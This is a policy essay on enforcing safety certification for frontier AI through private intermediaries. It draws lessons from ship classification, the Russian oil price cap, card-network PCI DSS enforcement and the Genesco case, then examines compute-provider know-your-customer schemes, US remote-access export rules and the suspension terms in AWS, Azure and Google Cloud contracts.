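The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship was 24 years old and certified by the Italian classification society RINA. Its owner had switched to RINA from Bureau Veritas the year before. The oil company Total had also approved the ship for charter. A Paris court convicted RINA, Total, the owner and the manager in 2008, finding that RINA had been careless in renewing the ship's certificate. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

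The *Prestige* suffered storm damage off north-west Spain on 13 November 2002. The Spanish authorities ordered it away from the coast, and it broke apart and sank six days later, releasing around 63,000 tonnes of oil. The 26-year-old ship was classed by the American Bureau of Shipping, whose surveyors had examined it that May. Spain sued the bureau in New York for more than $1 billion and lost. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that Spain had not produced enough evidence that the bureau had acted recklessly.

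Insurers, charterers and port officials all relied on the same inspections, so one classification society's mistake could mislead all of them. Total's vetting was supposed to be an independent check on the *Erika*, but it failed too. Courts also differed on whether societies were liable for poor inspections, with RINA held liable in France while the American Bureau of Shipping escaped liability in the United States.

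A shipowner pays the classification society that inspects its ship and can switch to another. IACS describes societies as independent bodies with no commercial interest in owning or operating ships, but they have an interest in keeping customers. Gard says that societies compete for ships and revenue, and that owners often switch after a disagreement over repairs, sometimes to find a less strict society. Weil describes the same behaviour in objecting to IVOs.

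Shipowners can change classification societies, but industry rules make switching less useful as a way to avoid repairs or restrictions. An owner insured by Gard must immediately tell the insurer about the change and disclose every outstanding repair or restriction. Members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) follow a common procedure for transfers between members. Under The Swedish Club's rules, insurance ends immediately and without notice if an owner moves to an unapproved society and does not report the change. Licensed AI verifiers could adopt the same remedy at little cost by requiring a developer's unresolved test failures to be passed on to any new verifier.

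European governments did not consider private remedies enough, and they tightened their control of the classification societies after both sinkings. A 2009 EU regulation allows the European Commission to fine a society or withdraw its recognition. Lawmakers kept the private inspectors and put a public authority over them, much as supporters of IVOs propose for AI.

### The Russian oil price cap

On 5 December 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia began using private companies in the shipping trade to enforce a price cap on Russian crude oil, rather than a safety standard. Companies in these countries could insure, finance or carry Russian crude bound for other countries only if the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less. Caps on refined products followed in February 2023. Insurers seemed well placed to enforce the caps because the 12 clubs in the International Group of P&I Clubs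 cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and nearly all are based in countries that backed the cap.

A liability insurer does not normally see what a trader pays for a cargo, so the rules let a club rely on a shipowner's written promise to respect the price cap, and let the shipowner rely on documents from its customers. A club that collected these papers in good faith had met its duty even if the price in them was false. The clubs had no way to check a price comparable to a class surveyor's inspection of a ship's steel.

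The price of Urals, Russia's main export crude, rose above $60 in July 2023. By then Russian exporters were already using a growing "shadow fleet" of tankers, many of them old, that operated without Western insurance or shipping services. Three estimates give a sense of its size:

- The International Group told a British parliamentary committee in 2024 that about 800 tankers had left its clubs as a result of the cap.
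- The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated that shadow tankers carried 4.1 million barrels of Russian oil a day in June 2024, up from 2.4 million a year earlier. This was about 70 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil exports.
- Allianz Commercial, an insurer, put the shadow fleet at around 17 per cent of the world's tankers in 2025, with close to 600 of them trading Russian oil.

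These figures cannot be added together, and none is a count of uninsured ships. A tanker outside the International Group may have cover from a Russian company or a little-known insurer elsewhere. Outsiders often cannot tell whether that insurer could pay for a large spill. Some insurance certificates are worthless. In 2025 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that Ro Marine, a small company in Norway, had sold sham ones to tankers in the fleet.

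The KSE Institute estimated that the alternative fleet cost around $10 billion, so avoiding the cap was expensive. The cap could not stop the trade because ports in India and China continued to accept the ships. In December 2024, Britain and several Nordic and Baltic states agreed to ask suspect tankers for proof of insurance as they sailed past. But coastal states have limited power over a foreign ship that is only passing through, and a captain can decline to answer.

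The cap also weakened the safety system it relied on. A tanker that leaves an International Group club no longer has to meet that club's conditions on class and repairs, and coastal countries face a greater risk of an oil spill that nobody can pay for. Governments may have judged the sanctions worth that risk. This is a reason to keep AI safety conditions separate from trade and foreign policy, since a developer that leaves the system for political reasons also escapes its safety checks.

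### How the card networks bind shops

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets out how businesses must protect card data. Its 12 main requirements cover firewalls, access controls, regular testing and other subjects. The large card networks published the first version in 2004 and later set up a council to maintain it. In most places no law requires a shop to follow the standard, so the networks enforce it through contracts.

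Visa has agreements with issuing banks, which give cards to customers, and acquiring banks, which process payments for shops. Visa's rules make each acquiring bank responsible for its shops' compliance with PCI DSS. The bank then passes the same duty to the shop through a flow-down clause in their contract. As Mondaq's *Visa Loses Motion to Dismiss in Genesco Case* explains, the shoe and hat retailer Genesco agreed with its two banks to follow the standard and Visa's rules, and to indemnify the banks. Visa could therefore charge a bank for a failure at Genesco, and the bank could recover the money from Genesco.

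Most small shops complete a questionnaire about their own security. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor they pay themselves, which creates the same conflict of interest as in ship inspection. Card networks can also learn of problems from issuing banks, which see fraud on their customers' cards and can trace it to a shop where all the cards were used. Visa sent Genesco's bank a report of such fraud in June 2010, six months before the company announced a breach.

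A shop that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards. Its bank may also add it to MATCH, a Mastercard database of merchants whose accounts banks have closed. Entries normally stay for five years. Other banks check the database before accepting a new merchant, so the shop cannot avoid the consequences by changing banks, much as a shipowner cannot avoid a detention by changing insurers.

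### Genesco's challenge to Visa

Between December 2009 and December 2010, intruders collected card data as it passed through Genesco's network. Genesco hired Trustwave, a security firm on the card industry's approved list, to investigate. Trustwave reported in January 2011 that Genesco had failed three of the 12 requirements, and that each failure had contributed to the breach. Visa then charged Genesco's banks, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, $13,298,900.16, and the banks collected the money from Genesco. Only about $10,000 of this was fines. Visa described the rest as reimbursement for the fraud losses and expenses of the banks that had issued the cards.

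Chief Judge William Haynes, who heard Genesco's lawsuit, quoted an internal review in which a Visa employee rejected one of the three Trustwave findings behind the bill, but agreed with the other two and identified a further violation. Under Visa's rules, a single violation that could have allowed the theft was enough, so the mistake did not necessarily change the result.

Visa's internal appeal offered little protection. Only the banks could appeal, Visa charged a fee, and its decision was "not subject to any challenge". Genesco and the banks spent months asking for information about how Visa had reached its findings. They abandoned the appeal in October 2012 because Visa would not supply all the information and they considered the process biased.

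Genesco sued Visa in March 2013. It had no contract with Visa, so it relied on rights it had taken over from its banks. Genesco argued that Visa had "no reasonable basis" for finding a violation, according to Out-Law News. In July the judge refused to dismiss two of the claims. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), he held that the assessments might be an unenforceable penalty under California law because they might bear no relation to actual losses. In November he also refused to give Genesco an early victory, leaving most of the main issues open.

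In late 2015 Genesco was still arguing that Visa had no data showing the theft of specific card information, according to Law360's *Genesco Inc. v. Visa, Inc. et al*. The two sides settled in May 2016 without a final ruling, and Genesco recorded a pretax gain of $9.0 million, about two-thirds of the sum in dispute. A smaller retailer might not have been able to wait three years or pay the lawyers.

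Another retailer won a dispute over a contract lower in the chain. Willkie (2019), also a law firm, reports that after data breaches at the liquor retailer Spec's, its payment processor, First Data, withheld its card payments to cover the networks' assessments. A federal appeals court held that the contract left those costs with First Data even though Spec's had not complied with PCI DSS. If a flow-down clause is loosely worded in any contract in the chain, the intermediary can be left to pay.

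### Compliance rates and breaches

Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, has published the share of organisations that met every requirement at an interim check. It peaked at 55.4 per cent in 2016, fell to 27.9 per cent in 2019 and recovered to 43.4 per cent in 2020. The sample covers only organisations that were already paying for an assessment, so it is a poor guide to compliance among small shops. The figures suggest that many companies fix their problems in time for the annual assessment and then fail to maintain their controls.

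In 2015 Verizon reported that none of the breached companies it had investigated over the previous ten years had been fully compliant at the time of the breach. This may mean that the standard works when companies follow it. But an investigator who arrives after a theft can check hundreds of detailed requirements, and will probably find one that the company failed to meet. The Genesco case makes this second explanation hard to dismiss. Verizon's figures do not compare breach rates between similar companies that did and did not comply, as a fair test would.

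Certified companies have suffered breaches. Heartland Payment Systems, a large processor that had passed its assessment, disclosed in January 2009 that thieves had broken into its network. Investigators later estimated that the thieves had stolen about 130 million card numbers. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March and restored it within two months. Heartland kept processing payments throughout, since cutting it off would have hurt the many shops that depended on it.

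### Which of these features frontier AI has

Enforcement in shipping and card payments works best when everyone can see a simple change in status. A bank or port official can look up whether a ship is in class without reading the survey. Frontier AI models have no comparable status, since even an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only how a company manages AI.

Compute providers already have contracts that could be used to enforce a safety standard. A provider could add a duty to hold a certificate to its terms of service, and pass that duty on to customers who resell its capacity. Because there are few large providers, the hyperscalers also have some of the power of a card network over developers that rent from them. The price cap on Russian oil shows the risk of relying on market share alone. The P&I clubs covered about 90 per cent of tonnage, yet Russia assembled another fleet within two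 years. A developer with its own data centres would not need to find an alternative provider to avoid the terms.

Enforcers have a weaker financial interest in AI than in shipping or card payments. P&I clubs pay for spills, and issuing banks bear much of the cost of card fraud, so both have a reason to want the standard enforced. A compute provider earns money from a developer's usage and would rarely pay for harm the developer's model did to third parties. Insurers would have more at stake, as Weil argues, but only for losses they had agreed to cover.

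Of all the features of these systems, the appeals process is the one AI enforcement should copy least. Genesco litigated for more than three years to recover part of its money, but it could keep selling shoes in the meantime. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a developer that lost access to computing over a mistaken finding could win its case after the model had lost most of its value. A compute provider that suspended service on safety grounds would need an outside reviewer able to rule within days, which neither Visa nor the P&I clubs had to provide.

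## What a compute provider can see and shut off

A compute provider controls the building, chips and network that a customer's model runs on, so it can cut the customer off at any time. But it usually can't tell which model the customer is running. Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data without permission, except to keep their systems working or to comply with the law. If providers had to refuse service to uncertified models, they would need to identify those models without breaking that promise, or change the promise.

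### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that compute providers could take on in regulating frontier AI: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

A compute provider acting as a securer protects a model's weights, training data and algorithms from theft. The provider typically manages the guards, firmware and network, while the customer controls its own staff's access and the data its programs produce. Heim and colleagues judge this arrangement good enough against opportunistic thieves if the customer also follows good practice, but almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state.

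As a record keeper, a compute provider stores who used which chips and for how long, which providers already do for billing. After an incident, investigators could use these records to link a model to a company.

A compute provider can act as a verifier by checking what a customer has claimed. Suppose a developer declares that it is training several models, each too small for a reporting rule to apply. The provider can compare that declaration with the chips' activity and flag a mismatch to the regulator. It could also withhold a large cluster of chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

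A compute provider acting as an enforcer can close an account, stop a job, or reduce the customer's number of chips while someone investigates. Providers routinely close accounts, but stopping a particular model is much harder. Heim and colleagues consider it impossible at present unless the provider inspects the customer's code or data. A provider that learned that one model had lost its certificate might therefore have to suspend the whole account, including unrelated products that other businesses rely on.

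Model catalogues are an exception, because the provider knows which models it is offering and can remove them. Hyperscalers sell access to ready-made models through these catalogues, such as Amazon Bedrock. Removing a model is more precise than closing an account, but it affects only sales through the catalogue. The developer could still serve the same model from chips it rents elsewhere.

### What billing and monitoring data show

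A provider can learn a lot about a customer's work without reading any of it. The table draws on Heim and colleagues' assessment of what each signal reveals and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Signal | What it can suggest | How easily a customer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and login locations | Who the customer is | Often possible, with false details |
| Number and type of chips ordered, and the network linking them | Whether the customer could train a frontier model | Hardly at all |
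| Chip-hours billed (one chip for one hour) | The most computing the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps whether the customer is training a model or running one | Possible, with a substantial loss of efficiency |
| Traffic between servers | Whether many chips are working on one job | Possible, perhaps with a substantial loss of efficiency |
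| Activity inside each chip | A closer estimate of the work done | Possible, probably with slower performance |

Frontier training should be fairly easy to spot. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between the chips and little traffic to the outside internet. They interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that the providers often already collected this kind of data to improve their services.

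Software can do some of the sorting. Classifiers trained on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Accuracy would probably be lower in a commercial data centre, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even at 95 per cent, a provider would misjudge 50 of every 1,000 jobs, which is a lot if each mistake could lead a regulator to investigate an innocent customer. A sensible provider would respond to an alert by asking the customer questions.

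None of these signals shows whether a model has passed a safety test. Developers could use the same chips for the same number of hours to produce either a carefully tested model or a dangerous one. The provider also would not learn what training data the developer used or whether the developer had switched on its safeguards.

Confidential computing may eventually fill part of this gap. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area that hides code and data from the provider but can prove selected facts about them. A developer could use it to prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. In principle, it could also prove that the weights in use matched the digital fingerprint on a certificate, which would let the provider act against one model without reading it. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully proven these methods in commercial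 use. Until then, confidential computing mainly makes it harder for providers to see customers' work.

### From a computing threshold to a refusal

Banks must identify their customers and judge the risk of serving them, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

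The scheme starts with a threshold, measured in the total number of operations (single multiplications or additions) that a customer's chips perform. The threshold would initially be set at the number used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and revised regularly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used 10^26 operations as its reporting threshold for most models.

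Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they need to convert operations into chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical peak in a common number format, the calculation is:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million ÷ 100,000 chips = about 694 hours, or 29 days

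The estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. Heim and colleagues give the example of around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours, for the same 10^26 operations. That implies about half as much useful work per chip. A provider that looked only at its invoices could therefore misjudge a customer's computation by a factor of two, and so be wrong about whether the customer had crossed the line. A better estimate would require data on how busy the chips were.

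The provider then watches for customers approaching the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of it. In the 100,000-chip example, the first would come after about 14 days and the second after about 23, leaving less than six days to finish the checks. Providers should normally have much more notice, because a customer can't order that many chips without negotiating with the sales team. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it from the start.

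To check a customer, the provider collects proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the identities of the people who ultimately own or control the company. It compares these with government registries. The customer also has to describe in general terms what the computing is for and, where relevant, who else will use it.

Some answers would lead to a report to the government. Egan and Heim's warning signs include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, having strong links to a "country of concern", having money from an unclear source, and requesting far more computing than today's leading models need.

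As a last step, the provider ends access for any customer that reaches the threshold without having completed the checks. The government could also order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules. The paper suggests that if the government made safe-development practices compulsory, providers might one day have to confirm that a developer follows them before granting access. A certificate could be required at the same point, and the provider could check it along with the company's registration papers.

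Providers would need a reason to comply. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. Compliance in American banking cost an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A compute scheme should cost far less because it would cover only a few very large customers.

### How developers could stay below the threshold

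A developer could stay below a computing threshold by splitting a run among several providers, much as bank customers have avoided reports on cash transactions above $10,000 by breaking them into smaller ones. If it split a run of 10^26 operations evenly among three providers, each would see only a third of the threshold, too little to trigger even the first warning.

Heim and colleagues reply that meaningful progress usually takes about ten times as much computing as the previous generation of models. If the threshold is just above what current models used, a developer would have to divide the training of a next-generation model among more than ten providers to stay below it, and few companies have enough chips to be one of them. The argument is convincing for a run of 10^27 operations but not for one slightly above 10^26, which a developer could hide by splitting it between two providers.

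Training across distant data centres is slow, but a developer can also train in stages, moving the partly trained model from one provider to the next. Providers could detect this by checking how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much it uses in total. A customer using 100,000 chips for ten days has reached only about 35 per cent of the threshold, but hardly anyone except a frontier developer needs that many chips at once. Providers could also share information about customers, as far as antitrust law allows.

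Distillation is harder to detect. A developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, which gives the smaller model some of the larger one's abilities with much less computing. The provider sees only the smaller model's training run. A regulator could add the computing used for the larger model to the total, but the provider would have no record of it if the larger model belonged to another company or ran elsewhere.

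Developers also use more and more computing after the initial training run. They improve models through further reinforcement learning, and many models give better answers with more computing to work through a problem. A threshold that counts only the initial run misses both uses. Egan and Heim left the computing used to run finished models out of their scheme, though they thought it might need oversight later. That computing matters for safety because it limits how many copies of a model can work at once and how fast.

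Developers who should be below the threshold can also exceed it. Egan and Heim note that development may take two to four times as much computing as the final run, because developers experiment first. A customer whose final run takes 3 × 10^25 operations could therefore pass 10^26 in total.

Hiding a run by deliberately using chips inefficiently is less of a worry, since the waste could add millions of dollars to the bill. Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. A threshold works well for deciding which customers to question, but providers can't rely on it to identify dangerous models.

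### Which developers rent and which own

Providers can cut off only developers that rent computing from them. Google trains its models in its own data centres, largely on chips it designed. xAI built its own large site in Memphis. Meta also relies mainly on its own data centres but rents extra capacity, including from CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, under a 2025 contract worth up to $14.2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have depended much more on rented computing, although both announced large dedicated data-centre projects in 2025.

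So a provider's power to refuse service is strongest against OpenAI and Anthropic and weakest against Google, which supplies its own computing. Egan and Heim still want companies with in-house computing to monitor their own use and keep records. Those records could help a regulator, but they would not give an independent party the power to refuse service. Heim and colleagues accept that such companies may need direct government inspections and whistleblower protections.

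The developers that rent have close financial ties to their landlords:

- Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, and within days OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services.
- Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024, and court documents from early 2025 put Google's stake at about 14 per cent. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity.

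These figures may soon be out of date because the companies often sign new deals, but they show why a hyperscaler would hesitate to refuse service. Microsoft would risk a very large order and the value of its own shares. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer with shared interests have unusually strong reasons to file false reports together, and they suggest extra outside scrutiny and, if necessary, limits on the partnerships. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

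A shareholder also has some reason to prevent a disaster, because its investment would lose value, but the shareholder can ordinarily lose no more than it invested.

A compute provider also has less leverage when a developer uses several suppliers. If Azure had cut off OpenAI in 2023, OpenAI would have struggled to find enough chips elsewhere. A developer with contracts at two or three hyperscalers can move some of its work, so a provider that acts alone is more likely to lose the customer than to stop a model.

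### Smaller providers, foreign providers and released weights

Providers smaller than the hyperscalers also have the technology to oversee their customers. Heim and colleagues found that companies such as Lambda and FluidStack collect much the same customer and billing information as Amazon or Google. But a small provider may depend on one or two large customers, and a provider in another country may have no legal duty to check its customers.

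Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes one such case. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly rented servers in Indonesia to get access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips that it could not lawfully have imported into China. The deal was worth around $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Even if each chip did twice the work assumed in the earlier calculation, INF Tech would have needed well over a year to reach 10^26 operations, so a scheme based only on that threshold would have missed the deal.

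Providers have even less control over a model once its developer releases the weights publicly. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model, and a customer can buy those chips or rent them without attracting attention. A hyperscaler could remove the model from its own catalogue but would not normally know if a customer had loaded a copy onto rented chips. For open-weight models, the useful time to intervene is therefore during training, before there is a finished model to certify.

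### American rules on checking customers

American law has adopted KYC only in part, and in a form aimed at foreign customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify account holders' identities, to combat malicious hacking. The department published a proposed rule in January 2024 that would also have implemented part of Biden's Executive Order 14110. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of all foreign customers and report any that trained very large models.

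The proposal gave providers little to enforce. Commerce could have told them to restrict foreign accounts, or accounts from a whole country, but only in response to a pattern of malicious cyber activity. American developers would have reported their own large training runs, but Heim and colleagues pointed out that nobody had arranged to verify those reports. Critics said the wider identity checks would do little against hackers and would make American cloud companies less competitive. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025.

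Congress has considered treating the rental of computing power more like the export of chips. A 2024 bill would have let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences when foreigners use American technology over a network (EIN Presswire, *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November 2026 (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*), and the bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

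Without the bill, BIS issued an interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and to chips already installed abroad if the operator later takes on such a customer. Data centres already serving these companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

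The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The BIS threshold is much stricter because it limits the computing power a customer can use at any time, however long the job lasts. It also adds together data centres that share work, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a job between an operator's linked sites.

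The rule makes customer checks a condition of getting chips. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including the customers' ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The duty passes from the chip seller to the data centre, much as card-security duties pass from Visa to a bank and then to a shop. Nvidia has reportedly gone further, telling customers it won't sell to any company that rents more than half of its graphics chips to Chinese firms.

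Nvidia's influence may be shrinking, however. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of leading AI developers' future computing agreements has fallen to 39 per cent, from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025, as the developers turn to their own chips and rival suppliers. The rule covers advanced chips from any supplier subject to American export law.

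BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had backed the bill in Congress, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Announcing the Senate version, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. BIS can answer that the rule is a logical extension of its existing controls on how companies use exported chips. That argument is stronger when a supplier is about to ship chips than when a foreign operator simply changes its customers.

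For AI safety, the larger limitation is that the licence requirement depends on who the customer is rather than on whether its model is safe. The rule also applies when someone uses the chips to train models for companies in the restricted group, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But an American developer can rent the same chips without a licence to train an uncertified model for American customers. The bill in Congress would not obviously change that, because its main definition of remote access, as summarised by Congress Docket, covers access by a "foreign person", although Commerce could add other forms of access by regulation. Requiring American developers to show a safety certificate before renting computing would almost certainly take a separate law.

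## What cloud terms of service allow and how providers have used them

A compute provider can refuse a customer without a new law. The standard contracts of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud already let each company suspend customers for many reasons, in some cases immediately. But none of their general terms requires a developer to show that its own model meets a safety standard.

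The largest developers probably don't buy computing on the standard terms. AWS's Service Terms allow for customers with a separate agreement. Its standard agreement lets AWS end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, and OpenAI is unlikely to have committed $38 billion over seven years on that basis. Companies rarely publish contracts of that size. The standard terms still show what providers thought they needed to forbid, and they bind many smaller developers and businesses that build on frontier models.

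### What the terms forbid

AWS's Acceptable Use Policy, last updated in July 2021, has only six prohibitions. Customers may not use the services for illegal or fraudulent activity, to violate other people's rights, to encourage violence or other serious harm, for child sexual exploitation, to attack computers or networks, or to send spam. They also may not "facilitate or allow others" to do these things, so a developer could break the policy if its own customers used its model in these ways.

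When AWS decides whether a customer has broken the policy, it may consider the customer's processes for preventing prohibited activity. After an incident, AWS could therefore count a developer's safeguards for or against it. But the policy sets no minimum for those safeguards and doesn't require anyone to test them beforehand.

Google has a similar list, which also covers customers' use of its AI agent services. It adds a ban on testing Google's services for vulnerabilities or evading their filters, unless the customer's contract allows it. The ban makes sense as a defense against attackers, but it could also deter outside researchers from checking whether safeguards work.

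Microsoft forbids customers to hack, spread malware or extract the weights of AI models. If a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, the customer must design the application to keep people's safety at a reasonable and lawful level during such a failure. Microsoft leaves the customer to judge whether the design meets that standard, and the customer must cover Microsoft's losses from any resulting claims, without a cap.

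All three companies forbid illegal use. Microsoft's wording is especially useful for enforcement because it covers any use prohibited by "law, regulation, governmental order or decree". If the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model and the developer kept serving it from Azure, the developer would be breaking its contract with Microsoft as well as the law. Providers could also use their existing contracts to enforce a law that made certificates compulsory. Until a legislature passes such a law, the ban on illegal use doesn't prohibit running a model without a certificate.

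### Suspension, notice and remedies

Under its Customer Agreement of June 2026, AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, provided it "reasonably determine[s]" that one of the listed grounds applies. These include a material breach of the agreement, a security risk to any third party, and use that could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. AWS doesn't have to wait for harm to occur. A model that gave strangers effective help with cyberattacks could plausibly meet the test, even if it had been certified. The agreement doesn't require AWS to suspend the customer in such a case.

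The procedure for removing specific content is a little slower. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or a material term, it notifies the customer, who has two business days to remove the content before AWS may disable it. AWS can skip the notice if the content is illegal or threatens its services, or if a government orders or requests removal. A model's weights would probably count as content.

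AWS can terminate a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and a customer in material breach has 30 days to fix the problem. AWS can terminate immediately if the problem behind a suspension can't be fixed or the customer hasn't fixed it within 30 days. It can also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". The standard agreement would therefore allow AWS to drop a developer because officials asked it to, even if they had no legal power to compel it.

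Microsoft's terms give customers more protection. One of its subscription agreements, published in March 2019, limits a suspension to the smallest necessary part of the service and to the time the problem lasts. Microsoft gives notice unless it reasonably believes it must act at once. If the customer hasn't dealt with the problem after 60 days, Microsoft may end the subscription and delete the data. It may also end a subscription after more than two suspensions in 12 months. Microsoft's newer Product Terms still limit suspension for unacceptable use to what is reasonably necessary.

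Google can suspend a single project, the unit in which a customer groups its cloud resources. According to Google's guidance, a suspension shuts down the project's running workloads, and Google emails the owners. According to an older Google support page, the company may suspend a project without warning if a violation creates a security emergency. The customer can appeal and should get an answer within two business days. This would be fast enough to help a frontier developer, but the reviewer works for Google.

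A customer whose service is cut off by mistake can recover very little. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and, beyond any credits it has promised, for services being unavailable. It caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the relevant service in the previous 12 months. It may also keep charging fees during a suspension. These limits reduce AWS's financial risk when it refuses service on safety grounds, even if it does so carelessly.

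Other parts of the same agreement weaken AWS's incentive to look for problems, because the customer has to cover AWS's losses if a third party sues AWS over the customer's use of its services. A P&I club, by contrast, enforces its conditions on ships partly because it would have to pay for a spill.

The companies also differ in how quickly they could add a safety requirement. AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version, which binds customers who continue to use the services. Microsoft normally keeps the terms of an online subscription fixed until the customer renews. AWS could therefore require certificates from its standard customers almost immediately, while Microsoft might have to wait for some subscriptions to expire.

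### Extra rules for customers of a provider's AI services

Customers that use a provider's AI services accept additional rules. AWS's Responsible AI Policy, last updated in January 2025, covers the AI services AWS provides, including other companies' models. It bars customers from spreading disinformation, deliberately bypassing safety filters, or using AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control.

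The policy also imposes a form of safety duty on customers that use AI for important decisions, such as medical diagnoses, hiring or lending. They must assess the risks, introduce suitable testing and human oversight, and give AWS information about their plans and compliance on request. These rules would cover a bank that uses a model to assess loans, but not the model's developer, unless the developer also used AWS's AI services.

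Microsoft requires more testing. The April 2025 version of its AI Code of Conduct requires customers to test applications built on its AI services "thoroughly, continuously" and subject them to human oversight. Customers that build systems that can act on their own must be able to monitor them, detect anomalies and intervene. Microsoft may cut off violators at its sole discretion. But the code doesn't specify any particular test or passing score, so a customer with weak tests could claim to comply.

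In June 2026, Microsoft extended the code to every model that customers deploy through Foundry, its platform for AI models and applications, according to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. Previously, the code covered only Microsoft's own AI services and the models Microsoft sold directly. Its rules still concern how customers use models. A model's developer doesn't have to pass a safety test before a customer can deploy the model.

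Some developers use cloud contracts to control their own customers. Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generation models, has the right to enforce the terms on which Microsoft offers them. A business that builds one of those models into an application must also bind its users to protective terms. This flow-down clause works like the one that passes card-security duties from a bank to a shop. The duties run from the developer to the people using its model, while a certificate requirement would need them to run in the opposite direction.

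### Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on 30 July 2026, comes closest to a safety condition on access to powerful models. It amends a customer's cloud contract and applies to features that Google designates as "Advanced AI". Customers must accept the addendum to use those features, unless Google agrees otherwise in writing.

The opening paragraphs of the terms link acceptance to a single project, so a company with ten projects could accept the terms for only one, as long as the other nine don't use Advanced AI. The customer accepts through Google's online console, and the person who clicks confirms that they have authority to bind the organisation.

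Section 1 contains the main change, in four parts:

- Part (a) sets the scope. Google must give 30 days' notice before it adds a generally available feature to the Advanced AI category after a customer has accepted. Google's existing promises about where it stores data and how it may use data for training continue to apply.
- Part (b) instructs Google to store the customer's prompts and the model's answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days. Google may review them with automated tools or, where necessary, have authorised staff read them. It may also combine data for this purpose. The instruction overrides any choices the customer made earlier.
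- Part (c) limits the purpose to ensuring safe and compliant use, which includes detecting violations of Google's Acceptable Use Policy, its separate policy on generative AI, and any other contract terms.
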